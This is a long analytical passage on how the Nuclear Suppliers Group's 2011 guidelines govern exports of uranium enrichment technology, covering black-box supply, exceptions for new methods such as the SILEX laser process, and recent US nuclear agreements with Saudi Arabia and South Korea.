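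In 2007, Germany had proposed a plan that would have come closer to a real test of black-box supply. A group of countries would own an enrichment plant on land that a host country had handed over to the IAEA, and an existing manufacturer would supply the machines as a black box. The host would preferably have no enrichment technology of its own, and no country could own a majority of the operating company. Glaser considered the black-box arrangement workable but doubted that the manufacturers would support it. Nobody built the plant, so black-box supply has still not been tried in a country that neither had nuclear weapons nor helped to develop the machines.

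### The objections of Canada, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey

The black-box condition, which the United States proposed in 2008, met more resistance than any other American addition. McGoldrick reports that both developed and developing members thought it threatened their chance of using enrichment technology.

Canada objected for commercial reasons. It wanted to be able to buy centrifuge technology and improve it over the years until it could compete internationally. A buyer that is not allowed to learn how its machines work cannot improve them, so it would always depend on the supplier for the next generation. In May 2008, Canada suggested that suppliers selling to a country in good standing should only have to consider a black box, or a plant handed over ready to run. The United States refused, and the two countries eventually agreed to limit the black-box condition to existing technologies.

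Areva's experience partly addresses Canada's objection. Areva could compete with Urenco using centrifuges it had not designed and could not copy, because customers buy enriched uranium and have little reason to care who built the machines. But Areva also owned half of the manufacturer and had a treaty right to buy its centrifuges on equal terms. A Canadian company that simply bought a plant would have had neither advantage, and its supplier might well have been its competitor.

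Canada's plan also faced commercial obstacles unrelated to the NSG. Glaser thought it extremely unlikely that any new company could break into the market for enrichment technology in the foreseeable future. He estimated that existing and planned plants would cover at least 75 per cent of the demand expected in 2030, and possibly all of it. If he was right, the black-box condition denied Canada an opportunity that it would have struggled to use.

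Spain and Switzerland argued more narrowly that if they ever joined Urenco, they should have access to its centrifuge technology like any other member. Paragraph 7(d) of the final text accommodates them by letting partners in a joint enrichment enterprise share enabling technology if they agree to do so. Because sharing requires agreement, joining would not guarantee access. France's Areva became an equal owner of ETC on terms that expressly kept the secrets from ETC's shareholders, and Spain or Switzerland might have received a similar offer.

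By the Budapest meeting in June 2009, most members were prepared to accept the condition. McGoldrick suggests that this was partly because black-box sales had become normal practice. Areva's American subsidiary helped to fund his study, but the published treaties support him on this point. The United States could also answer the charge of double standards, since it had accepted a black box on its own territory.

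Turkey held out longer. It objected generally to refusing states in good standing, and the objection applied here too, because under black-box supply suppliers withhold part of the technology from every buyer, however good its record. Turkey could also point out that Article IV of the NPT covers the exchange of information as well as equipment. Suppliers would reply, as they do to other arguments from that article, that the right to use nuclear energy doesn't entitle a state to a company's designs.

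How much a buyer loses with a black-box plant depends on why it wants to enrich uranium. Glaser calculates that a country could pay four times the market price for enrichment at home and raise the cost of its nuclear electricity by less than 10 per cent. A government that fears an interruption in its fuel supply might accept that cost as insurance, and a black-box plant would provide much of the security it wants. The country would no longer need foreign companies to enrich its uranium, though it would need one to replace its centrifuges or expand the plant.

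### Why reprocessing has no such clause

Paragraph 7 does not apply to reprocessing, and the Guidelines contain no black-box condition for it, mainly because little about the technology is still secret. McGoldrick notes that governments declassified reprocessing many years ago, while centrifuge technology remains classified. A supplier could still withhold the engineering details of a particular plant, but it could not keep the buyer from learning the basic process.

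A limit like the one in paragraph 7(a) would not work either, because the plutonium from a conventional reprocessing plant can be used in a weapon as soon as it leaves the plant. The Guidelines therefore put more weight on controlling the material. Under paragraph 8, which the group left unchanged in 2011, supply agreements should, where practicable, require the two governments to agree on how the buyer reprocesses, stores and uses material suitable for weapons.

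The trade in reprocessing technology has followed a different pattern as a result. France played a major part in transferring technology to Japan, a non-nuclear-weapon state, for its large plant at Rokkasho. In the 1990s, the US Department of Energy also cooperated with Japan on reprocessing fuel from another type of reactor. Both suppliers justified the cooperation by saying that Japan already had the technology, and neither claimed to have black-boxed any of it. By 2011, suppliers had therefore shared reprocessing know-how with Japan while withholding centrifuge know-how from countries with hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

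### How well the box would hold

Even a well-run black box cannot conceal everything from the operator. According to Glaser, the manufacturer assembles the centrifuges at the plant and seals the most sensitive parts inside a casing, and the machines need no maintenance that would require opening them. But Glaser writes that the operator can still work out much about their performance from the outside and see how they are arranged into a working plant, and that its staff learn over the years to run one well.

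This knowledge would help a country build its own enrichment plant, but it would not be enough. Glaser argues that the reliability of a modern centrifuge depends mainly on how its parts are manufactured, which even someone who saw inside a machine would not learn. He estimates that developing centrifuge technology takes 15 to 20 years and finds that outside help has shortened this by only a few years. A black box should therefore slow down a buyer that wants to copy its plant, but nobody can tell by how much from the sales made so far.

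Black-box supply offers less protection if a government seizes the plant. McGoldrick warns that a country could take over a facility, take a machine apart, and use what it learned to improve its own centrifuges. This would break its promises to the supplier and probably to the IAEA. The other NSG members would presumably cut off its nuclear trade, but the supplier could not take back what the country had learned.

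A government that wanted weapons material quickly could expel the inspectors and use the purchased plant itself, without copying anything. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the head of the IAEA, warned in 2003 that a state with a fully developed fuel cycle could probably produce a weapon within months of breaking its commitments. Paragraph 7(b) makes a second, secret plant harder to build but does not address this danger. The defences against misuse of the purchased plant are the 20 per cent limit, the plant's design and the inspectors. Suppliers could add another by owning part of the plant or helping to run it, which paragraph 6(e) encourages but does not require.

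Black-box supply also does not prevent leaks from within the supplier's own organization or its contractors. Khan got his designs from inside Urenco's supply chain, not by opening a machine in a customer's plant.

The wording of paragraph 7(b) leaves suppliers considerable discretion. "Should" matters least, since the Guidelines are not binding and use it almost everywhere. "As far as practicable" matters more, because the supplier decides what is practicable, and a buyer that insists on training its own engineers can make secrecy seem less practicable. "Seek" is as weak here as in paragraph 7(a). Paragraph 6(a) contains a plain instruction not to authorise a sale if the buyer fails a criterion, but paragraph 7(b) has no such instruction for a buyer that refuses the black-box terms.

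The loose wording may make little difference for an established manufacturer. ETC and Russia's Rosatom would guard their designs even without NSG rules, because a customer that learned to make centrifuges could become a competitor. Glaser expected both companies to hesitate even over black-box sales to unfamiliar partners, since too much of their intellectual property would be at risk. The wording matters more if the seller is a government that has less to lose commercially and wants an ally or needs the money.

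McGoldrick sees no guarantee that all members will interpret "black box" the same way. He writes that how much the box hides from the buyer depends on the technology, the supplier's conditions and how well the controls work. The NSG has no procedure for settling disagreements about what its Guidelines mean. If a supplier agreed to teach a buyer's engineers part of the design and still called the sale a black box, the other members could object but not overrule it.

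## Exceptions for new enrichment methods and multinational companies

The negotiators wrote the black-box condition in paragraph 7(b) with centrifuges in mind, and they relaxed it in two cases. Under paragraph 7(c), partners may share what they know about a still-unproven enrichment method, as Canada had wanted. Under paragraph 7(d), the partners in a multinational enrichment company may share manufacturing secrets with one another, which addressed a concern of Spain and Switzerland.

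### When a method counts as new

The black-box condition covers methods that had produced enriched uranium "on a significant scale" by 31 December 2008, a few weeks after negotiators finished the clean text. Partners may develop any other method together until they are about to deploy a prototype. From that point at the latest, any transfer of the resulting plants and equipment should follow the black-box terms.

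The text published by the IAEA defines a prototype as a system or facility operated to generate technical information to confirm the "technical potential or viability" of a process for separating uranium isotopes on a large scale. The definition sets no size limit, so a single machine could qualify if its operator wants to find out whether a full plant would work.

Viski points out that "significant scale" is undefined, which matters because a bomb requires far less enrichment work than a power industry does. The United States used electromagnetic separation to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but the method never became a commercial source of reactor fuel. It could therefore count as proven in 1945 or as still new, depending on whether a government measures scale by bombs or by reactor fuel.

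The clean text applied the black-box condition by name to gaseous diffusion, centrifuges, electromagnetic separation and laser enrichment, if a member government held them at the end of 2008. The final text has no such list. No laser process had reached commercial production by 2008, so a supplier can now treat laser enrichment as new.

The United States had once taken a harder line on laser technology. When it pressed Russia in 2000 not to sell the technology to Iran, it considered lasers too costly for making reactor fuel but suited mostly to making weapons material, according to press reports cited by McGoldrick.

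| Question | Clean text, 2008 | Final text, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the black-box condition cover laser enrichment? | Yes, if a member held the technology by the end of 2008 | Only from the prototype stage, unless it had already worked on a significant scale |
| When do controls on a new method begin? | Before a "test loop or other analogous prototype" | Before a prototype |
| Who settles the terms for a new method? | Governments propose them and the NSG decides | The black-box terms apply, but a supplier may propose others and should consult the NSG |

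The last change gave suppliers the most freedom. The clean text would have let any member block the terms for a new technology. Under the final text, a supplier may propose "alternative arrangements" to make cooperation easier. The supplier should consult the group about these arrangements but does not need its approval.

The arrangements for new enrichment methods should be "equivalent" to the black-box terms, but the text does not explain how they could then make cooperation easier. A treaty like those that protect Urenco's centrifuge secrets would keep a new method from third countries, but not from a buyer that had helped develop it.

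Read literally, neither paragraph 7(b) nor 7(c) would apply if one company developed a new enrichment method entirely in its home country and then exported a plant. Paragraph 7(c) refers to "cooperative enrichment enterprises", which by definition involve several countries or companies from at least two countries. The negotiators probably did not intend this gap, because the same sentence of 7(c) refers to participants working "individually or jointly". The criteria in paragraph 6 and the 20 per cent limit would apply in any case.

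### SILEX, an Australian process in an American plant

The laser process closest to commercial use is SILEX, which Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve invented in Sydney in the 1990s, according to their company, Silex. Its laser light excites gas molecules containing uranium-235 and leaves those containing uranium-238 largely unaffected, so the operator can then separate the two.

General Electric acquired the rights in 2006. Acton writes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that few people took much notice, even in the nuclear industry, because decades of research had made laser enrichment look like another commercial dead end. An American venture, Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), now holds the rights. Silex has owned 51 per cent of GLE since 2021, and the Canadian uranium company Cameco owns the rest.

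Silex transferred the process itself. GLE has an exclusive worldwide licence to commercialise it, and the two companies develop it together in Sydney and in Wilmington, North Carolina, according to Silex's *Global Laser Enrichment*. In return, Silex receives up to $20 million as the project reaches milestones and a permanent royalty of at least 7 per cent of enrichment revenue. McGoldrick's list of recent transfers describes Urenco's American plant as black-boxed but does not use the term for SILEX.

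A centrifuge manufacturer can supply a black box by sealing a finished machine and training the customer to run it. Silex probably could not have done this in 2006, because no finished SILEX machine existed. The American engineers had to enlarge the equipment, find out why it failed and redesign it, which required understanding how it worked. They also developed know-how of their own, some of which the Australian inventors may not have had.

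In 2012, GLE received a US licence for a plant in North Carolina, but low uranium prices delayed the project, according to *SILEX*, an essay from CSIS, a Washington research institute. At Wilmington, GLE went from bench-scale experiments to an industrial-sized separator, according to the NRC.

In May 2025 GLE began large-scale tests there, which it expected to produce "hundreds of kilogrammes" of enriched uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Pivotal laser enrichment demonstration testing under way*. By October an outside company had confirmed that the process had reached level 6 of 9 in technical maturity, which corresponds to a pilot-scale demonstration. GLE still has to demonstrate the process with full-scale production equipment.

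On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed GLE to build and operate a $1.76 billion plant at Paducah, Kentucky, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). The plant will start with depleted uranium left over from an old government enrichment plant next door, raising its uranium-235 content from between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent to the natural 0.7 per cent. The licence also allows enrichment to 8 per cent, according to the Bulgarian news report *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* (Fakti.bg). Silex hopes eventually to make fuel enriched to up to about 20 per cent, which would require further permission. GLE plans to begin production by the end of 2030 but has not made its final decision to invest.

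Paragraph 7(c) did not govern this transfer, which began five years before the rules and went to a nuclear-weapon state. But the case shows what the clause would allow if the buyer were a country without nuclear weapons. The Wilmington tests closely fit the definition of a prototype, since GLE ran them to show that the process would work on a large scale. The black-box terms would therefore have applied by May 2025 at the latest, and arguably when GLE first ran its test loop. By 2025, however, the American side had been working on the technology for almost 19 years.

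The clause puts later transfers of "facilities and equipment" under the black-box terms, but it does not require partners to return or stop using the know-how they shared during development. A government that wanted to learn a new enrichment method would therefore do better to join the project early than to buy a plant later.

GLE could still sell sealed SILEX equipment to a third country once the design is final, and Australia should have a say in any such sale. Under paragraph 9(b), a buyer should need the original supplier's consent before passing on enrichment technology. This rule also covers transfers to nuclear-weapon states.

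### Sharing secrets among partners

Paragraph 7(d) covers both proven and new enrichment methods. In it, suppliers recognise that partners in a cooperative enrichment enterprise may hold, share and transfer enabling technology among themselves if they agree to do so through their established decision-making processes.

Two of the three Urenco countries, Germany and the Netherlands, have no nuclear weapons, so without this exception a British engineer who sent a centrifuge drawing to Dutch colleagues might have violated paragraph 7(b). The clause also accounts for the parts that enrichment companies buy through international supply chains, though these shipments remain subject to the rest of the Guidelines.

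But the definition of a cooperative enterprise would also fit much newer and looser partnerships. Consortia and multinational corporations both qualify. The text sets no minimum shareholding or minimum age for the enterprise, and it does not require a partner to contribute any technology. A supplier's company and a buyer's state company could set up a joint venture and agree to share the designs, which would give the buyer know-how that suppliers should avoid giving to a customer.

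The buyer's country would still have to meet the criteria of paragraph 6, the supplier's government would still have to authorise the transfer, and the technology's owner would have to be willing to share it. Areva owned half of the Enrichment Technology Company without having access to its secrets, and an established manufacturer has little reason to offer a newcomer better terms. The developer of an unproven process has a weaker bargaining position, because it may need a partner's money and have little except knowledge to offer in return.

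GLE itself appears to meet the definition, since its owners are from Australia and Canada. Paragraph 7(d) would not prevent Silex and Cameco from sharing the laser technology with each other, although national export laws might. Cameco can profit from the Paducah plant without knowing how it works. In September 2026 it agreed to buy everything the plant produces, so a Canadian company may enter the enrichment market in a way that Canada's negotiators were not discussing in 2008.

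### Multinational plants instead of national ones

Paragraph 6(e) keeps the 1970s instruction almost word for word. Suppliers should encourage buyers to accept supplier or multinational involvement instead of purely national plants, but buyers may decline.

The case for shared plants is that foreign partners can see what happens inside them, and that a host government that seized one would be taking other countries' property. A share in a plant may also satisfy a country that mainly wants a secure supply of fuel. But McGoldrick found little enthusiasm for the idea among the owners of existing plants in 2011. Some plants were already multinational, but their owners generally accepted only industrialised countries as partners.

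McGoldrick named one exception, Russia's international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia. Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and possibly Armenia and Mongolia, seemed to have decided against enrichment of their own because of it, though Iran had not. This is modest evidence of the centre's influence, because McGoldrick also observed that very few countries without the technology had shown real interest in getting it soon.

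By 2016 the group had added a paragraph on another alternative, buying fuel. Under this paragraph, number 12 in the edition the IAEA published that year, suppliers should encourage buyers to make the fullest possible use of the commercial market and other international fuel services.

Paragraphs 6(e) and 7(d) can work against each other. A country that takes the suppliers' advice and joins a multinational project may become a partner with access to the designs. If the partnership broke up, it could take that knowledge home and be better able to build a secret plant than a country that had insisted on a national plant, which should be supplied as a black box.

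The severity of the conflict depends on what "joint development or production effort" means in the definition of a cooperative enterprise. If "production" means making centrifuges or other equipment, paragraph 7(d) covers manufacturers and developers, and a country that only owns part of a plant remains an ordinary customer. If it also includes making enriched uranium, almost any plant of the kind paragraph 6(e) recommends would qualify. The text is ambiguous, but the narrower meaning makes better sense of the two clauses together, since suppliers are unlikely to encourage shared plants in order to spread equipment designs.

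Suppliers can avoid the problem by combining a multinational plant with black-box machines, as in the German plan of 2007. Glaser argues that such projects would need black-box supply. The Guidelines allow this combination, because paragraph 7(d) lets partners share secrets but does not oblige them to. Paragraph 6(e) does not call for suppliers to insist on it.

### The five-yearly reviews

Under paragraph 7(c), members are to review the arrangements for enrichment exports every five years, beginning in 2013, to take account of changes in technology and commercial practice.

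There appears to be no public account of any of the reviews, but the group keeps its discussions confidential, so members may still have held them. If the first review took place on time, it had no visible effect on these clauses. The November 2016 edition repeats paragraphs 6(e), 7(c) and 7(d) without substantive change, including the 2008 cut-off date and the undefined "significant scale". Reopening the text would have risked reviving disputes that had taken seven years to settle.

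The next review is due in 2028, when the Paducah plant will probably still be unfinished. Members could set a later cut-off date to bring newer methods directly under paragraph 7(b), but that alone might not cover SILEX, because by then the process may have produced only the few hundred kilograms of enriched uranium that GLE expected from its tests. Governments could still disagree about whether that is a significant scale.

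## How suppliers have applied the rules since 2011

A company that wants to export an enrichment plant applies to its own government, not to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Officials decide under national law, so paragraphs 6 and 7 affect the decision only if the government has written them into that law or chooses to follow them. Governments seldom publish these decisions, but their cooperation agreements are easier to examine. Since 2025 the United States has discussed enrichment with Saudi Arabia and South Korea, on terms that test the 2011 rules in different ways.

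### From guideline to licence

An American sale has to pass through four stages:

1. The two governments sign a nuclear cooperation agreement, which officials call a "123 agreement" after a section of the Atomic Energy Act.
2. The president sends it to Congress, which has 90 days of continuous session to block it.
3. The exporter gets permission from the Secretary of Energy to share nuclear technology abroad. For enrichment and reprocessing, the secretary must approve each case with the State Department's agreement.
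4. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the export of equipment.

The Arms Control Association lists nine conditions that U.S. law sets for a 123 agreement. Several match the promises a buyer makes under paragraph 6(a), such as permanent safeguards, physical security, and American consent before the buyer passes anything on, but none requires an Additional Protocol.

Congress moved US law closer to paragraph 6(c) in its defence authorisation act for 2020. The act bars the president from submitting the proliferation assessment that must accompany a nuclear cooperation agreement if the other country has no Additional Protocol. But according to the Arms Control Association, the president can waive this restriction by reporting to Congress on how the agreement would serve national security without contributing to the spread of nuclear weapons. A president can therefore lawfully approve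 a sale that a supplier following paragraph 6(c) would refuse.

American rules are stricter than paragraph 7 of the Guidelines, which only calls on suppliers to "seek" a 20 per cent enrichment limit and conditions against unauthorised copying. Under a regulation that the Energy Department revised in 2015, the energy secretary may approve enrichment work abroad only if the recipient accepts both.

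In the European Union, the 2021 dual-use regulation covers nuclear equipment as well as ordinary dual-use goods. Exporters need a licence to send enrichment equipment out of the EU, or even from one member state to another. National authorities issue the licences and must take into account their governments' commitments in groups such as the NSG. The regulation therefore obliges them to consider paragraph 6 but not to follow it. If another EU government has refused essentially the same sale in the past three years, they must consult that government first but may still approve the sale.

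The NSG has no penalty for a government that departs from the Guidelines. China joined the group in 2004 and kept building power reactors in Pakistan, which does not have comprehensive safeguards. Other members objected that this broke paragraph 4. China replied that its earlier agreements with Pakistan covered the reactors, and finished them.

### The Emirati agreement

In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates made a legally binding promise to have no enrichment or reprocessing on its territory, a much stricter commitment than the terms of paragraph 6. American politicians call this the "gold standard", and many also include an Additional Protocol in the term.

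Paragraph 6 restricts only what NSG members sell. The Emirati promise also rules out a plant bought from a government outside the group, or one that Emirati engineers design themselves. It covers the routes that India, Iran and Pakistan took, which the Guidelines cannot block. In return, the Emirates gained access to American nuclear technology. They bought their first reactors from South Korea, but the agreement mattered for that sale too because the design contained American technology.

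Few other governments have been willing to promise the United States that they will give up enrichment. A country that does so also risks seeing a neighbour get better terms. The United Arab Emirates foresaw this and secured a clause that lets it reopen its agreement if another state in the region receives more favourable terms, as Saudi Arabia may now have done.

### What the Saudi agreement allows

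Saudi Arabia has no power reactors yet, but it plans two large ones and wants to master the whole fuel cycle. American and Saudi officials negotiated for more than a decade, but the talks stalled because Saudi Arabia would not renounce enrichment and reprocessing or adopt an Additional Protocol. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has defended an agreement that does not require either commitment, although as a senator he co-wrote a bill that would have required both.

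Before the Trump administration considered Saudi enrichment, the Biden administration had included some form of it in an offer tied to Saudi recognition of Israel, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). But Biden's plan included an Additional Protocol, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*.

The two energy ministers signed the agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. It would last 30 years. The Straits Times reported that it allows Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium, while Trump has said that it does not. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the agreement and has reviewed the text, quotes a provision under which uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing". Saudi Arabia would therefore need American consent to enrich this uranium, but it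 has not promised to forgo enrichment.

The governments would have to complete a two-year study of enrichment and of conversion, the step that turns uranium into gas for centrifuges, before discussing whether to transfer a plant or technology. Any enrichment would at first be limited to 5 per cent, which is enough for most power reactors. Going up to 20 per cent would require a second study. Paragraph 7(a) of the Guidelines allows 20 per cent from the start, so the agreement is stricter on this point.

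The Washington think tank FDD (2026) writes that Saudi Arabia needs prior American approval to reprocess used fuel. The subject is still open, however. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*, the administration's November 2025 report to Congress listed reprocessing as a possible area of cooperation.

A sale of enrichment technology would be a first for the United States. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport 2026) states that the country has never supplied such technology under a cooperation agreement. The Arms Control Association makes the broader claim that Washington has never directly transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country without nuclear weapons. That goes too far on reprocessing, since McGoldrick describes American cooperation with Japan in the 1990s.

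### Inspections without an Additional Protocol

Instead of an Additional Protocol, the two governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. The agency's Board must approve the agreement, which must be in force before any joint nuclear work begins.

The agreement includes several measures from the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia would have to describe each building where joint work takes place, report relevant imports from the United States, and give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Inspectors could enter with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already on site, and could take environmental samples.

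These powers apply only at "covered sites", where the two countries work together. All enrichment, conversion and reprocessing under the cooperation agreement must take place at these sites, so inspectors would have good access to an American-supplied plant. Elsewhere they would rely on the ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement. Mining and uranium processing by Saudi Arabia alone would probably fall outside the new arrangement. If visits to a covered site did not answer the agency's questions, the two governments would have to consult the agency, but Saudi Arabia does not appear to have promised access to other locations.

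WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi has called the inspection provisions satisfactory. AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026) reports that Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies complained that Washington was not asking for the highest standard available. They may be judging different things. The arrangement looks well suited to detecting misuse of the American plant. But a government that wanted a weapon could secretly build a second plant, as Iraq tried to do before 1991, and the arrangement adds little to the IAEA's ability to find one.

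### Is a black box planned?

Several reports say that the United States would supply any enrichment plant as a black box. The Atlantic Council adds that American companies would run it. But the published agreement does not describe how such a plant would be built or operated. The details may be in two side letters that the administration has classified. Senators from both parties asked the administration to release the letters, but it declined.

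Under the public text, the United States would not transfer certain restricted data, including centrifuge design information. This follows the first instruction in paragraph 7(b) of the Guidelines, to avoid transferring enabling technology. The reported plan for Americans to run the Saudi plant would go further than the Guidelines. Local engineers would learn much less than they would from an ordinary black-box plant, which the buyer runs and where its staff gain years of experience.

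The Arms Control Association warns that some information could still reach the Saudi government during the joint study, through what the Saudi nuclear regulator may need to know, or through what Saudi Arabia needs for its declaration to the IAEA. The government could also seize the plant if relations broke down. Another danger is an attack on the plant, since Yemen's Houthi movement has already struck Saudi infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*.

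It is also unclear whose enrichment technology the Saudi plant would use. The 2011 Paris agreement would not allow European centrifuge technology supplied for new American plants to be transferred to Saudi Arabia. Using the SILEX laser process would require Australia's consent. An American-designed centrifuge would avoid both problems, but the United States has little civil enrichment capacity and is trying to replace Russian fuel, which American law will bar after 2028.

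The joint study may also consider technologies that still need development in the United States. If Saudi Arabia became a partner in developing one of them, paragraph 7(c) would let the partners share enabling technology until the prototype stage. The agreement's bar on restricted data would then protect the technology more than the Guidelines would.

Davenport cites a Wall Street Journal report that a further term would let Saudi Arabia pursue enrichment after ten years, alone or with another foreign partner, if the study does not support enrichment. If the report is right, Saudi Arabia has accepted a ten-year version of the Emirati promise. A foreign partner in the NSG would still have to apply paragraph 6, but the Guidelines would not cover a plant that Saudi Arabia developed itself.

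### Saudi Arabia under paragraph 6

The table applies the criteria to Saudi Arabia as of late 2026.

| Condition | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|
| Active refusals of dual-use goods by more than one member (calls for extra restraint) | Not public |
| 6(a)(i): NPT party in full compliance | Yes, with no evidence of a violation |
| 6(a)(ii): no open safeguards case | Yes, as far as is publicly known |
| 6(a)(iii): adheres to the Guidelines and has reported effective export controls | Doubtful |
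| 6(a)(iv): agreement with the supplier | Yes, once the 123 agreement takes effect |
| 6(a)(v): commitment on physical protection | Yes, in principle, under the same agreement |
| 6(a)(vi): safety standards and conventions | Probably, as a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety |
| 6(c): comprehensive safeguards agreement in force | Yes |
| 6(c): Additional Protocol in force | No |
| 6(c): "pending this" alternative | Arguable |

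Saudi Arabia rescinded the small quantities protocol to its comprehensive safeguards agreement in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Such protocols suspend most routine inspections in countries with very little nuclear material.

Critics have concentrated on Saudi Arabia's lack of an Additional Protocol, but the criterion on export controls may be just as awkward for the United States. According to the administration's own proliferation assessment, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Saudi Arabia could formally meet the criterion by declaring that it follows the Guidelines and reporting to the Security Council that its controls are effective. The United States would then have to accept a report that contradicted its own assessment. Saudi Arabia could close this gap by passing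 the necessary laws while the study is under way.

The Additional Protocol requirement is harder to meet, because Saudi Arabia has refused to adopt one. The Arms Control Association treats a sale without it as a rejection of the Guidelines. Washington could cite the exception written for Brazil and Argentina, which covers "appropriate" safeguards agreements and does not limit these to regional arrangements. The Saudi arrangement would involve the IAEA and need its Board's approval, so it could fit that wording.

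The Saudi arrangement fits the purpose less well than the Brazilian-Argentine system, because Saudi Arabia has given no sign that an Additional Protocol will follow. The additional Saudi inspections would also cover only sites of American cooperation, while the Brazilian-Argentine system covers all nuclear material in both countries. The administration does not seem to have made the argument so far, and its unclassified assessment does not discuss the agreement's effect on the Guidelines.

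A supplier should also weigh "any relevant factors" under paragraph 6(b). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". Such a threat is highly relevant, even though it does not violate the NPT, and it also bears on the non-proliferation principle in paragraph 10.

The United States has not yet departed from paragraph 6, because the paragraph concerns authorising transfers and Washington has authorised none. It should consult the other NSG members before any transfer begins. That would mean discussing the terms of its sale with the governments of its commercial rivals, because the members include Russia, China, France and South Korea, whose companies Saudi Arabia has invited to bid for its first two reactors.

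### Where Congress stands

Democrats in both chambers introduced resolutions to block the agreement. Zengerle reported the House resolution on 17 September in *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The Senate version followed on 15 October, according to *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from Senator Jeff Merkley's office. On 3 December the Senate was about to vote, and aides expected a close result.

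The resolution was unlikely to stop the agreement even if the Senate passed it. Republicans controlled the House until January, and Trump could veto a resolution that passed both chambers. Unless both chambers acted, the agreement could take effect after 14 December.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The new Congress could pass a law making exports to Saudi Arabia conditional on an Additional Protocol. After the American agreement with China, Congress similarly tied export licences to a certification of China's conduct. Trump could veto such a law too, but he may not have the final say on enrichment, because if the two-year study began in December 2026, it would end only weeks before he leaves office in January 2029.

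The day after the signing was complete, Trump said that the agreement depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement does not mention this condition, and Saudi Arabia has long wanted a path to Palestinian statehood before joining.

Rubio's main argument for the agreement is that Saudi Arabia would otherwise build its nuclear programme with China or Russia. This is plausible for reactors, since companies from both countries are bidding, but weaker for enrichment. Both governments belong to the NSG and should apply the same condition on the Additional Protocol, and neither has supplied enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia despite existing nuclear cooperation. Russia also has a commercial reason to refuse, because Rosatom likes to sell fuel for the lifetime of the reactors it builds. But an American sale without an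 Additional Protocol would make it easier for either government to justify a similar sale.

### South Korea: consent without technology

South Korea has wanted more freedom to enrich and reprocess for decades. Its 2015 agreement with the United States allowed it to enrich uranium to less than 20 per cent if a high-level commission of the two governments agreed. Washington had long opposed using this option. In November 2025 Trump reversed that position, and the two governments announced American support for a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with the 2015 agreement and American law. The Arms Control Association reported in September 2026 that they were still negotiating the scope of the enrichment programme, which would not involve American technology.

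Under a 123 agreement, a country needs American consent to enrich or reprocess material that the United States supplied or that was produced with American equipment. Much of South Korea's used fuel is subject to this requirement. When the United States consents, it lifts a restriction that it imposed itself, and it does not have to send South Korea any equipment.

Paragraphs 6 and 7 apply only to transfers, so they do not govern such consent. The United States does not have to check the criteria, consult other NSG members or insist on a black box before giving it. If South Korean engineers developed a centrifuge themselves, the black-box condition would not apply to it. South Korea could then expand the plant, improve the machines and perhaps offer them for export, subject to the rules it accepted as an NSG member.

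Building everything at home would be slow, though. Glaser estimated that developing centrifuge technology takes 15 to 20 years, and even a country with strong manufacturing might want to import parts. If South Korea bought centrifuge components or a complete plant from another NSG member, paragraphs 6 and 7 would apply to the sale.

South Korea would probably meet the criteria. It belongs to the NSG and has had an Additional Protocol in force since 2004. That year it disclosed that its scientists had carried out undeclared experiments, including laser enrichment of a tiny amount of uranium. The IAEA's Board expressed concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance, and the case is now closed. A cautious supplier could still cite the experiments, or South Korea's 1992 promise to North Korea, as relevant factors under paragraph 6(b).

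The two American policies therefore favor the country with the weaker case under paragraph 6. Saudi Arabia may receive an American plant even though it has no Additional Protocol, while South Korea would have to find its technology elsewhere. There is some logic to this, because Saudi Arabia would learn less from hosting an American-run plant than South Korea would from building its own. But a country's record, which the 2011 criteria were supposed to reward, has not decided who gets access to American technology.

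### A consortium with Iran, and new plants in the United States

In talks that Oman mediated in the spring of 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional enrichment consortium, in which Iran would share a plant with its neighbours. Iran wanted the plant on its own soil, while the United States wanted enrichment in Iran to end. The United States and Iran had not settled the matter when Israel attacked Iran in June.

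The Guidelines would have had a limited effect on such a project. NSG members would have had to disregard paragraph 6 to supply a plant in Iran, because the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance that June and Iran had stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021. But Iran makes its own centrifuges and is not a member of the group, so a consortium that used Iranian machines would not have needed a transfer from a member. A member that instead supplied a plant in a neighbouring country would have had to deny Iranian partners access to the designs, which paragraph 7(d) allows.

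By September 2026, the United States and Israel were again at war with Iran, and Trump was suggesting that Iran suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. The Arms Control Association warns that the Saudi agreement makes both a long suspension and a regional enrichment plant harder to negotiate. Iran has always objected to terms stricter than those its neighbours accept, and a country that can get its own arrangement with Washington has less reason to share a plant.

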